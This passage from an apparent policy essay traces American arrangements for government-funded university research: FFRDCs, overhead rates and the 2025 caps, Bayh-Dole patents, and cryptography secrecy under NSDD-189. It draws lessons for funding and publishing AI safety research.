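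Seidel, a historian at Los Alamos, concludes that the university ran the laboratory and its younger competitor at Livermore, California, in name only. Pelfrey describes a more equal relationship in the postwar decades. The government set the priorities and the budget, but it could not fire the staff, who were university employees with broad freedom to choose their methods. University presidents also argued that university management let the laboratories' directors give Congress unbiased advice. Professors on a faculty committee in 1970 were more critical, and called the university a "benevolent absentee landlord".

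In the 1990s the government replaced the modest payment with a larger fee tied to performance. The university's president now needed more than twenty people to oversee the laboratories, a job that one scientist and a secretary had once done. The basic difficulty remained. The university was answerable for security at Los Alamos, but it was not allowed to know about the laboratory's most serious security problem, the FBI's suspicion that a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee, was spying. The FBI told the laboratory's director but forbade him to inform the university's president, who found out only a day or so before the newspapers reported Lee's dismissal in 1999.

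Lee admitted to one count of downloading classified information, and the judge later freed him and sharply criticised the government's conduct. But the affair, followed by complaints about purchasing, helped end the university's sixty years of holding the Los Alamos contract without competition. In 2005 it had to bid for the contract, and did so with three private companies.

### Lincoln Laboratory, FFRDCs and UARCs

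MIT chose its role more deliberately when the Air Force asked it to work on air defence after the first Soviet atomic test. In 1951 it founded Lincoln Laboratory, away from its campus in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Engineers there developed SAGE, a network of computers that combined reports from distant radars and directed fighter aircraft towards intruders. IBM manufactured the computers. MIT did not want to spend years installing and maintaining the system, so in 1958 many of the staff moved to a new non-profit, MITRE. This let MIT keep the research and give up the routine engineering, an option California never really had at Los Alamos.

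Los Alamos, Lincoln and MITRE's defence centre all became federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets the government's purchasing rules, defines FFRDCs in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. An agency may sponsor one for a special long-term need that its own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet as well. A university, a non-profit or a company can run an FFRDC, but it must be autonomous or a clearly separate unit of its parent organisation.

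An FFRDC gets access to government and supplier data that an ordinary contractor would not see, including companies' confidential information. In return it must avoid organisational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and not use its privileged position to compete with industry. If two companies are building rival radar systems for the Air Force, each can let Lincoln's engineers examine its design, because Lincoln will not bid against it for the production contract. An FFRDC may work for other customers if the law allows it and the private sector cannot do the work.

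The rules also require "objectivity and independence", though an FFRDC is much more independent of industry than of its sponsor, which supplies most of its money and can decline to renew the agreement. An FFRDC for AI, which some people have proposed, would face this problem if its findings were likely to embarrass its sponsor. The limits on competition can also keep a centre out of research that its staff are qualified to do. AI Forge, for example, excludes FFRDCs.

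A university affiliated research center (UARC) is always part of a university, and education is one of its purposes. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins is now a UARC. The Defense Department gives a UARC long-term work without competition to preserve a particular skill, such as underwater acoustics. Outside that core work, a UARC can usually compete for research contracts if it manages any conflict of interest. This gives a university more freedom than an FFRDC does, but a company has less assurance that the people examining its secrets will never become competitors.

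Neither form determines who owns inventions. A later contract for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the University of California also runs, lists inventions that the university cannot choose to own, including those from work on nuclear waste and from a consortium developing batteries.

### The dispute over secret research at MIT

James Killian, who was president of MIT when it founded Lincoln Laboratory, argued that universities had kept secret research under control by moving it elsewhere. In *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts* (Killian, 1982), he wrote that practically all of them banned it from their campuses after the war, while the armed services paid generously for open research. MIT was an exception, since its Instrumentation Laboratory, in buildings around the edge of the campus, designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for submarine-launched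 nuclear missiles.

During the Vietnam War, students and some professors demanded that this work stop. They held a one-day research stoppage in March 1969, and that autumn demonstrators picketed the laboratory. They said that more accurate missiles with several warheads would speed up the arms race. They also argued that people cannot openly criticise secret research, and that a university that depends on military money will gradually choose its problems and staff to suit the military. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981), written by activists at Berkeley, likewise argued that the Pentagon shaped research careers through grants, consulting fees and seats on advisory panels.

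The laboratory's defenders replied that professors should be free to choose their research, including defence research, and that students learned engineering there by building systems that had to work. University of California presidents defended their own laboratories by arguing that elected leaders decided whether the country needed nuclear weapons, and that a university performed a public service by helping to carry out the decision. This is a reasonable defence of working for a democratic government, but it does not explain why a university in particular should do the work, especially when most of its professors cannot examine it.

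A panel of professors, students and laboratory staff recommended that MIT keep both laboratories, look for more civilian projects and reduce secrecy. Charles Stark Draper, who had founded the Instrumentation Laboratory, doubted that civilian sponsors would replace the military money, and civilian funding did fall far short of what was needed. In 1970 MIT decided to give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which in 1973 became an independent non-profit named after Draper. MIT kept Lincoln, where the work was further from finished weapons.

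Some critics had opposed this solution, including the linguist Noam Chomsky, a member of the panel, who thought that a separate laboratory would do the same work with fewer people watching. He was largely right, since Draper's engineers went on to design guidance for the next generation of submarine missiles. The separation made MIT's teaching and finances less dependent on weapons work, but the university gave up whatever influence it had over that work.

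Congress also barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent" military purpose, through the Mansfield Amendment to the military authorisation for 1970. It soon relaxed this rule to require only that the research have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, a "potential" relationship to a military purpose. According to Science for the People, the department's spending on basic research fell by nearly half in real terms between its peak in 1965–66 and the mid-1970s. The amendment can explain only part of this fall, because spending peaked several years before it.

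### The CERT Coordination Center and rival software companies

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another and disabled several thousand machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Experts at several universities worked out how to stop it, but they had no reliable way to tell everyone else. Within weeks DARPA had set up the CERT Coordination Center to handle such emergencies, placing it at the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department.

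CERT also began to receive reports of vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. Competing vendors often used the same code, so one flaw could affect many of their products. A company that found one might hesitate to tell its rivals, or might use the news against them. It was easier to tell CERT, because it sold no operating system and could not punish anyone.

A typical case began when a researcher confidentially reported a flaw. CERT checked the report, worked out which vendors the flaw might affect and sent each of them the technical details. The vendors then prepared patches while CERT collected their statements about which products were vulnerable. Finally, CERT published an advisory that told users how to protect themselves. The vendors did not have to show one another their source code or agree on a joint product.

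In its early years CERT generally waited to publish a flaw until a patch or other protection was available. This gave attackers less help, but it also let a slow vendor delay the warning. Critics complained that some flaws went unpublished for months while attackers already knew about them, and that the advisories contained too little detail for users to test their own systems. In 1993 some of these critics started Bugtraq, a mailing list on which people published full details of flaws, often without waiting for the vendor.

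In October 2000 CERT changed its policy so that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendors had a patch. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair required a change to a basic internet standard. Supporters of full disclosure still thought 45 days was too long, while vendors with complicated products could reasonably find it too short. But because the deadline was fixed in advance, a vendor could no longer postpone publication just by doing nothing. CERT could not order anyone to write a patch, so the threat of publication was its main source of pressure.

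Early access caused further trouble. In 2001 CERT's parent institute and a trade association founded the Internet Security Alliance, whose paying members could receive warnings before the public did. Critics objected that a publicly funded centre was selling early access to information that researchers had given it for free. In 2003 someone posted several of CERT's unpublished reports on a public mailing list. CERT had already sent them to the affected vendors, as its method required, and suspected that one of the recipients had leaked them.

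## American rules for overheads and patents in peacetime

Most American university research takes place on ordinary campuses, under grants and contracts far smaller than the one for Los Alamos. Federal money for this work became permanent after 1945, so the government needed lasting rules for overheads and patents, two issues that OSRD had settled in a hurry. Universities that take federal money for AI safety research today must follow those rules.

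### From flat rates to negotiated rates

After the war, many agencies paid overheads at a flat 8% or 15% of direct costs. Much of the Defense Department used the more generous Mills Formula, which tied a university's rate to its reported overhead spending. *The Indirect Costs of Knowledge*, an essay by Brice Bowrey for the Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes, describes the 1950s dispute over which approach was right.

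Robert Cutler, President Eisenhower's former national security adviser, led a committee that studied the question for the NSF. He wanted every agency to adopt the Mills Formula. His committee argued that teaching, research and community service were parts of one institution, so a university that lost money on research would have less for its students and patients.

Alan Waterman, the NSF's first director, thought a university should bear part of the overheads when its own professors had proposed and directed the research. He also wanted universities to have "some equity in the work" so that they would not come to depend on the government. His argument suits grants better than contracts, since a university has less reason to subsidise work that the government has specified.

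Actual costs eventually replaced flat rates. Every few years a university's accountants gather its overheads into two groups, or pools. The facilities pool includes depreciation on buildings, electricity, maintenance and security. The administration pool includes the grants office, accounting, compliance staff and the running of departments. The university works out how much of each pool supports research, and a federal agency audits the figures and negotiates the rate:

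rate = research share of both pools ÷ modified total direct costs

The modified total is the university's direct spending on research, minus certain categories. The Uniform Guidance, the government's rulebook for grants, excludes major equipment, building work, tuition, patient care, stipends and travel for people attending conferences or training, and any amount above $50,000 in each subaward (money passed on to a partner institution). These items can be very expensive without creating much extra administration.

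### One award, worked through

Suppose a university with a 60% overhead rate wins a grant to study backdoors in language models. This example uses real categories with invented figures.

| | Direct costs | Part that earns overheads |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $560,000 | $560,000 |
| Supplies, travel and rented computing | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Graduate tuition | $70,000 | $0 |
| Servers | $130,000 | $0 |
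| Subaward to another university | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |

If a grant has $1,000,000 in direct costs and a 60% overhead rate applies to only $700,000 of them, the overheads are $420,000 and the whole award is $1,420,000. The overheads are therefore 42% of the direct costs and just under 30% of the award. Press reports often miss the difference between these shares and the quoted rate. For example, *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) puts the overheads on a $1 million grant at about $600,000.

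The example is close to the average. In data from more than 350 institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, Azoulay and colleagues found that negotiated overhead rates averaged 58%, while the agency paid 42%.

The university collects no overheads on the servers in the example, but the cost of their power, cooling and security enters the facilities pool and slightly raises the overhead rate on every other project. Researchers who spend mostly on salaries therefore subsidise those who buy a lot of computers. A university may recover its costs overall and still lose money on a project that needs a lot of hardware.

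### Stanford and the cap on administration

A system that reimburses actual costs gives universities little reason to economise, and some reason to classify as many costs as possible as overhead. Stanford's overhead rate rose from 58% in 1980 to 78% in 1991, according to *Technically Allowed* (2019), a history of the affair. Stanford's professors objected to the increases, as did Paul Biddle, the Navy official who oversaw the university's research contracts. Biddle's complaints led to an inquiry by a House subcommittee under John Dingell.

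The investigators found that Stanford had charged the government for a yacht and for antiques in its president's house. The president, Donald Kennedy, admitted that some charges were accounting errors but defended many others as allowed by the rules. He announced his resignation in July 1991. Biddle also sued Stanford as a whistle-blower, but the suit failed.

The yacht attracted the most attention, but Kennedy's defence arguably did more damage to the system, because it suggested that honest accountants could charge taxpayers for things that had little to do with research. The government responded by capping the administration part of the rate at 26 percentage points for all universities. The facilities part has no such cap. In the example above, administration could account for at most $182,000 of the $420,000, so at least $238,000 would have to be for facilities.

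The cap on administrative overhead has stayed at 26 percentage points since 1991, while the government has added rules on security, ethics and foreign partners. A university that has already reached the cap gets no extra money for hiring someone to protect a developer's model, unless the sponsor agrees to cover that person's salary as a direct cost. Partners in AI safety research should therefore include security staff in the project budget from the start.

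### The 15% caps of 2025

On 7 February 2025 the NIH announced that, from the next business day, it would pay overheads of only 15% on both new and existing grants. It expected to save $4 billion, which it planned to spend on the direct costs of research. In the example, a 15% rate would cut the overheads from $420,000 to $105,000, and the university would lose 22% of the whole award. IFP's *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a policy brief based on the study by Azoulay and colleagues, estimates that most institutions would lose 15% to 20% of their NIH funding.

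The Departments of Energy and Defense and the NSF soon announced caps at the same level. State attorneys general, medical associations and universities sued the NIH, and a federal judge in Boston blocked its policy. An appeals court unanimously upheld her decision in January 2026. By then, judges had also blocked the other agencies' caps, according to Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*.

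The appeals court relied partly on Congress's response to an earlier proposal. In 2017 the first Trump administration proposed a 10% cap, arguing that private foundations paid similar rates. Congress rejected the idea and added a condition to the NIH's funding that prohibited new caps, as Law&Crime's *Trump admin cannot strip billions in funding from NIH research grants* explains. The court found that the 2025 policy violated this condition and the agency's own regulations. It did not decide whether 15% was enough, and Holland & Knight's *The NIH-Proposed 15 Percent Indirect Cost Rate Cap Is Out* (2026) notes that the NIH still has lawful ways to change its rates.

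The administration let the deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass. Congress had meanwhile barred agencies, until 30 September 2026, from changing how they reimburse overheads. A stopgap law then extended government funding to 11 December, and such laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions.

But the White House budget office, OMB, had already proposed another approach in May 2026. Its rewrite of the Uniform Guidance would have agencies prefer applicants with lower overhead rates, all else being equal. This would give universities a reason to ask for less, without capping their rates. Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules* (2026) describes other changes that may matter more. Political appointees would review grants without being bound by the advice of scientific reviewers, and agencies could end a grant that no longer served their priorities.

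The stopgap law prevents OMB from finishing this rule, or a substantially similar one, before 11 December. More than 100 organisations told Congress in November that agencies including the NSF were getting around the freeze by proposing similar rules themselves (Knott, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, 2026). In early December Congress had still not agreed on what would follow the stopgap. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB was preparing for another stopgap, lasting until 31 March. Unless Congress renews the freeze, OMB can finish the rule from 11 December, though opponents are likely to challenge it in court.

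### Whether universities should get less

The best argument for lower rates, which Stanford illustrated, is that universities have a weak incentive to spend less when the government pays whatever they spend. Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, says in *Science* (2026), a report to the president, that overhead payments support "administrative bloat" and that the money should go to real scientific infrastructure instead. Supporters of caps also point out that universities accept much lower rates from foundations.

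Universities reply that buildings and accountants cost the same whoever pays for them. Government rules create many of the administrative costs, and the cap already makes universities pay for some of them. Foundations often let researchers charge as direct costs what the government counts as overheads, which weakens the comparison between the two. Azoulay and colleagues found that a 15% rate would fall most heavily on the institutions with the closest links to commercial patents and new drugs.

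The critics are right about incentives, but a sudden cut to 15% is a poor remedy. It would penalise a university for having an expensive laboratory as much as for having too many administrators. Waterman's idea of sharing the cost could justify paying somewhat less than the full amount, but universities would need time to find the rest of the money.

In 2025, research associations including the Association of American Universities proposed an alternative called the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. It would charge more supporting costs to the projects that cause them and leave a smaller general charge for everything else. For example, only projects that needed a secure computer room would pay for it. This would make budgets easier to understand and remove some of the hidden subsidy for hardware, but it would also require more accounting for each project. Azoulay and colleagues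 compared the main options, including a higher flat rate of 40% to 50%, and concluded that none was best in every respect.

### The Bayh-Dole Act

The wartime argument over patents continued for decades, and different agencies followed different policies. In 1980 the Bayh-Dole Act gave universities, other non-profits and small businesses the first claim to inventions they made with federal money. A presidential memorandum extended the policy to larger companies in 1983. OSRD's long form, which companies once had to fight for as an exception, became roughly the normal arrangement.

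*Subpart 27.3* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation sets out the patent rules for contracts, and grants to universities follow much the same rules. The university must tell the agency about an invention and can then choose to keep title. If it does, it must apply for a patent on time. If it misses a deadline or decides not to pursue the patent, the government can take title, and the university normally keeps a free, non-exclusive licence.

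When the university keeps title, the government gets a free and irrevocable licence to use the invention anywhere in the world, or to have others use it on its behalf. The licence covers civilian as well as military purposes, which the NDRC had wanted in 1940 and failed to get. But it does not let a company use the invention in its own products. An AI developer might be able to use a patented safety method in work for the Pentagon and still need the university's permission to use it in a chatbot.

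An agency can also "march in" and require the owner to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. It can do this if the owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to use, if health or safety needs are going unmet, if the owner fails to meet federal requirements for public use, or if an exclusive licensee breaks a promise to manufacture in the United States. The owner can contest the decision. No agency marched in during the Act's first four decades.

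In a few cases, the government can refuse from the start to let a university own its inventions. An agency may refuse in "exceptional circumstances", if it determines that this would better serve the Act's aims, and an intelligence agency may refuse to protect its work. Other exceptions cover foreign contractors and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons and naval reactor plants. Even when an agency cites national security, the university can usually still choose to own any invention that turns out not to be classified. It can also ask for a review of the agency's decision.

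### Whether the Act helped

Supporters argue that companies will not spend years developing an early invention if a rival can copy the result. Liotta (2026), an Emory University chemist who helped to develop early HIV drugs, makes this case in *Despite Trump Cabinet member's claim, taxpayer-funded science pays dividends*. He describes spending years looking for a company willing to pay the enormous cost of bringing the drugs to market. He adds that before 1980 the government licensed fewer than 5% of the patents it owned from university research.

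That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because many defence contractors could already keep the inventions they wanted, so the government's collection included many that nobody had thought worth owning. Some universities could also get title to their inventions before 1980 through agreements with individual agencies. The economists David Mowery, Richard Nelson, Bhaven Sampat and Arvids Ziedonis argued in *Ivory Tower and Industrial Innovation* (2004) that university patenting was already growing before the Act, and that the expansion of biomedical research and stronger patent protection would have increased it anyway.

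The largest claims come from advocates of the Bayh-Dole Act. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *New Report Shows $3.3 Trillion in U.S. Economic Output from Bayh-Dole Innovation* (2026) counts more than 19,000 new companies and 17,000 products between 2001 and 2025. Its headline figure is for gross output, which counts some value more than once as goods pass between companies. The estimate for GDP is about half that, at up to $1.7 trillion over 30 years. Both figures rely on a voluntary survey, and neither shows how much would have happened without the Act. There is strong evidence that universities have licensed many useful inventions, but much weaker evidence that they needed this law to do so.

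### Proposals to claim more for the government

In September 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that taxpayers were getting no return on university research and that the government should share in the patent income. *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal* (Chan and Tierney, 2026) discusses his proposal for the government to take up to half of the royalties while universities keep title to the patents. Chan and Tierney, both lawyers, think that a government with a financial interest in the patents might help universities enforce them. Critics expect the proposal to leave universities with less money for research and less reason to look for licensees.

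The debate has since widened to include suggestions that the government manage its research like a venture fund. Allen (2026) attacks these suggestions in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*. He runs the Bayh-Dole Coalition, so his opposition is to be expected.

Another proposal, draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would let agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to use march-in rights. Congress's auditors reported in early 2026 that the draft was still unfinished and that agencies did not agree on it. The change might also affect very few drugs. Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026) cites an estimate that only 18 of the 883 drugs approved since 1985 rely entirely on patents that could qualify for march-in.

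### Software that everyone should use

The usual case for exclusive rights fits a drug far better than an AI safety method. A company that licenses a molecule may have to pay for years of clinical trials before it can sell anything. A developer that reads about a better way to detect poisoned data can often have its own engineers try it within weeks. The public also benefits most if every developer uses the method, so an exclusive licence would defeat the purpose of the research.

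C4IP (2025), a group that campaigns for strong patent rights, includes software among the industries that depend on them. The claim has some merit when somebody has to do a lot of work to turn a prototype into a reliable tool and maintain it. But a company can charge for that work without owning the underlying method, as many do with open-source software.

The Bayh-Dole Act covers only inventions that are or may be patentable, plus new plant varieties. Much of what a safety project produces is code, test data and papers, which other rules cover. Under a typical federal grant, the university can own the copyright in its code, and the government keeps a free licence to use it for federal purposes. Neither the Act nor these grant terms require the university to give the code to AI developers.

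March-in rights are not much help either. A dangerous flaw in widely used models might well count as an unmet safety need, but the funding agency would have to show this, and the patent owner could appeal. If the agency won, developers would get a licence to the patent but not necessarily the code, the data or help from the people who wrote the code.

A funder that wants wide adoption should therefore set the terms for sharing the research in the award. It could ask the university to publish its results, release its code under an open licence, and either forgo patents or license them free to everyone. The university can agree to this voluntarily, but to force it to give up title to its inventions, the agency would have to declare exceptional circumstances, which is slower and invites a dispute.

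If a developer and a federal grant each pay for half of a project, the government gets a licence and march-in rights for any invention made under the grant, whatever the university has promised the developer. The partners can avoid surprises by separating the privately and federally funded work or by accepting the federal terms for both.

A rule proposed by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would stop researchers from charging publication costs to a federal grant unless a law required the payment or the agency approved it in advance. Researchers would also need explicit approval to charge for attending a conference. AI researchers present much of their work at conferences, so an agency could slow the spread of a safety method by refusing approval, without classifying the method.

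## Cryptography and the rule for secrecy in open universities

The government can stop a result from being published by classifying it. This rarely affected ordinary university departments in the first decades after the war, because most universities had banned secret research from their campuses. In the 1970s, academics began to publish important new work on cryptography, the science of codes. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had done most of the work in the field. The resulting dispute lasted about ten years and led to the rule that still governs secrecy in federally funded university research.

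### A cipher that anyone could read about

Older ciphers used the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so two people had to share the key safely before they could write to each other. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed public-key cryptography, in which each person has a pair of keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key will unscramble it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon found a practical way to do this with prime numbers.

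A toy version starts by multiplying the primes 3 and 11 to get 33. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the coded message. The recipient raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private key, but nobody has a practical way to recover primes hundreds of digits long from their product. Because the method is so simple, a short mathematical paper was close to being a working design, which made it hard to restrict designs without also restricting basic research.

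In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium that included papers on the new ciphers. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, wrote to warn that the talks might violate the Arms Export Control Act, under which military cryptography counted as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that he worked for the NSA. The IEEE went ahead, though professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

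### A secrecy order and a quarrel over grants

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret. If he explained its principles to anyone except federal agents, he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The letter included no reason, end date or information about appeals. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

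Meanwhile, the NSA and the NSF disagreed about who should fund such work. In 1975 a researcher with an NSF grant asked whether only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research, and the NSF's lawyers found no such restriction. Two years later the NSF agreed to send the NSA its cryptography proposals for comment, but it would not accept objections without reasons. In 1978 the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested that the NSA start its own small programme for unclassified research.

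In 1980 Inman told the NSF that publishing the likely results of two proposals, from Adleman and Rivest, would seriously harm national security. The NSA suggested that both men contact it about funding instead. The NSF chose to fund Adleman itself, on the condition that he report any result that might need classifying and hold back publication for up to 60 days while the government decided. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this condition. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF negotiated new wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981. The NSA made its first unclassified grant in the 1982 fiscal year. Because the NSF could also fund them, neither man had to accept whatever terms the NSA might have set.

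### Voluntary review before publication

In 1980 the American Council on Education, with NSF money, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA, which would also decide what counted as cryptography. They rejected this partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary, as they had not sought or received security clearances. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system, so they designed one.

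1. The author sent a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time.
2. The NSA returned it promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explained them as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal could still ignore the advice.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and that a voluntary system could be a first step towards a compulsory one.

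By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a fair number of them evidently complied, though the total does not show whether the reviewed papers included the most sensitive ones. The review changed very little of what cryptographers published. The NSA was still dissatisfied, because the journal and the agency considered a paper at the same time, so a "blockbuster" might get into print before the agency could react.

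### The Corson report and NSDD-189

By then the dispute had spread to other sciences. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research, and officials used export rules to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. The Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. His panel reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired a significant amount of American technology, but that little of it had come through universities or open publication.

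The panel wanted basic research to stay open, but it saw "gray areas" between open and classified work where the government might reasonably impose some controls. According to Goodwin's *Making waves* (1987), it preferred to write these controls into research contracts instead of using export rules or classification.

President Reagan set a simpler rule in September 1985 by signing *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually called NSDD-189. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. If national security requires control over the results of federally funded fundamental research at a university, the government must classify them. Agencies should decide whether to classify the research before they fund it, though they can review it later. They may not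 restrict how researchers carry out or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

The rule did not allow for Corson's gray areas, but its exception restored some of them. In a covering memo, the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, reminded agencies that they could still use existing laws to control unclassified information. A year later his successor, John Poindexter, issued a policy to protect "sensitive" unclassified information in computer systems, and defined "sensitive" broadly enough to include agricultural data. Goodwin called the directive that set the rule an "uneasy truce".

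Even so, requiring agencies to classify what they want to control has two practical advantages. An official with the proper authority has to take responsibility for the decision, and a university usually knows before it accepts funding whether it can publish.

### The rule in 2026

NSDD-189 is still in force, but other rules now limit what it protects. American export law covers knowledge as well as goods, so teaching a controlled technology to a foreign student in Boston can count as exporting it. The results of fundamental research are exempt if the researchers intend to publish them. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that the exemption generally applies only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons.

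If a university studies an unreleased AI model under a contract that lets the developer veto the paper, it might need an export licence before a foreign student can work on the project, depending on the technology and the student's nationality. The veto, which the company wanted for confidentiality, would then have triggered a national-security control that no official had requested.

Controlled unclassified information causes a different problem, because a laboratory that borrows one controlled dataset from the military may have to keep it on a separate system and check every paper that draws on it. In August 2025 the Defense Department reaffirmed NSDD-189 and told its staff to avoid publication reviews of fundamental research unless a law or regulation requires them. COGR (2025), an association of research institutions, welcomed this guidance but warned that new rules for controlled information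 could make it harder to tell which research counts as fundamental. Since November 2025, defence contracts have been able to require certified computer security from anyone who handles such information, which generally means meeting 110 requirements.

In June 2026 the government proposed a common framework for controlled information in all federal contracts (Lee, 2026, *The FAR Overhaul's CUI Rule Heads to Formal Rulemaking*). An earlier draft had explicitly excluded fundamental research. EDUCAUSE, which represents university IT departments, asked for objective signs that unmarked information is likely to be controlled. Without them, a university could break the rules by guessing wrong.

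Most of the other recent restrictions concern who researchers work with and still let them publish their results. Congress has barred the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, from funding fundamental research done in collaboration with institutions on a list of security concerns. The list has 130 entries, mostly Chinese, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). In August 2026 the department gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their foreign links. The American Council on Education objected that this implied wrongdoing without evidence.

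The audits led to more than 80 terminations and related actions, some precautionary and involving organisations not on the list. These figures come from the department's own statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. In July the NSF announced a similar ban, to take effect in the 2027 fiscal year. Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) describes the terms. An American university that wanted to study AI risks with one of the listed Chinese universities would probably need private money.

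### What wartime secrecy orders did to invention

The best evidence on the harm done by such restrictions comes from the Second World War. In July 1940, Congress revived the Patent Office's power to order secrecy, and the office used it on more than 11,000 applications, about one in 25. Patent examiners sent anything that seemed relevant to defence to staff from four war agencies, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for a secrecy order. According to Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, more than half of all patents in fields such as radar and synthetic materials became secret at the height of the war, and in some cases 90%.

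Nearly all the remaining secrecy orders ended on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 might have stayed secret for years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to measure the orders' effects. He compared secret patents filed in different years, measuring each against open patents from the same field and year, to see whether later patents cited them. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy.

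For inventions from outside OSRD's contractors, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent from 1945 than one from 1940. Most of the difference came from patents filed three or four years after the original, and the difference then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented some early follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the ideas.

Gross also compared companies' patenting before and after the war. Companies with a larger share of their applications in a field made secret were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without OSRD contracts. Some companies may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead, but Gross thinks they more likely changed their research, because large companies were less affected even though they would have found it easier to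 switch to trade secrets.

The secrecy also extended to products. DuPont's catalogues for 1944 and 1946 included almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, compared with about a tenth of other new terms. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

The orders kept technology out of print. New words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and in the text of other patents only from 1945. This is good evidence about publication, but it cannot show what foreign spies found out.

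OSRD's contractors had no detectable loss of citations. They had a government customer and could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers. This suggests that secrecy does less damage when a large enough group can still use the result. That is encouraging for any partnership that shares sensitive findings only among its members.

### Which results to hold back

The case for restriction is strongest when people need time to protect themselves, because nobody can undo a publication. In 1982 the United States still used some encoding equipment from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on machines meant to last until 2030. A paper that exposed a weakness in such equipment could have helped an enemy long before the government could replace it. AI has a close equivalent in models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies if a researcher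 publishes a reliable way to remove their safeguards. A brief review is a small burden on an author compared with that risk.

The case for openness is that defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Wallerstein noted that businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could damage national security. Public-key cryptography went on to protect online banking and shopping, but an agency concerned with foreign codes had little reason to put that benefit first. Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether it is justified. The Study Group had to accept the NSA's concerns as a working hypothesis because it could not see the evidence.

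The evidence supports openness for most research. Corson's panel found that universities leaked little of importance, and Gross found that secrecy did real harm. The exception is a result that gives specific instructions for an attack before a defence exists. Even then, a fixed deadline like the 60 days in Adleman's grant is valuable, because people who want secrecy have to make their case before it expires.

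### Commercial secrecy in AI

The cryptographers' system would be hard to copy in AI. Wallerstein pointed out that their field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and that the NSA understood the subject because it used cryptography itself. AI has many thousands of researchers, and the people best qualified to judge a sensitive paper often work for the company whose model the paper criticises.

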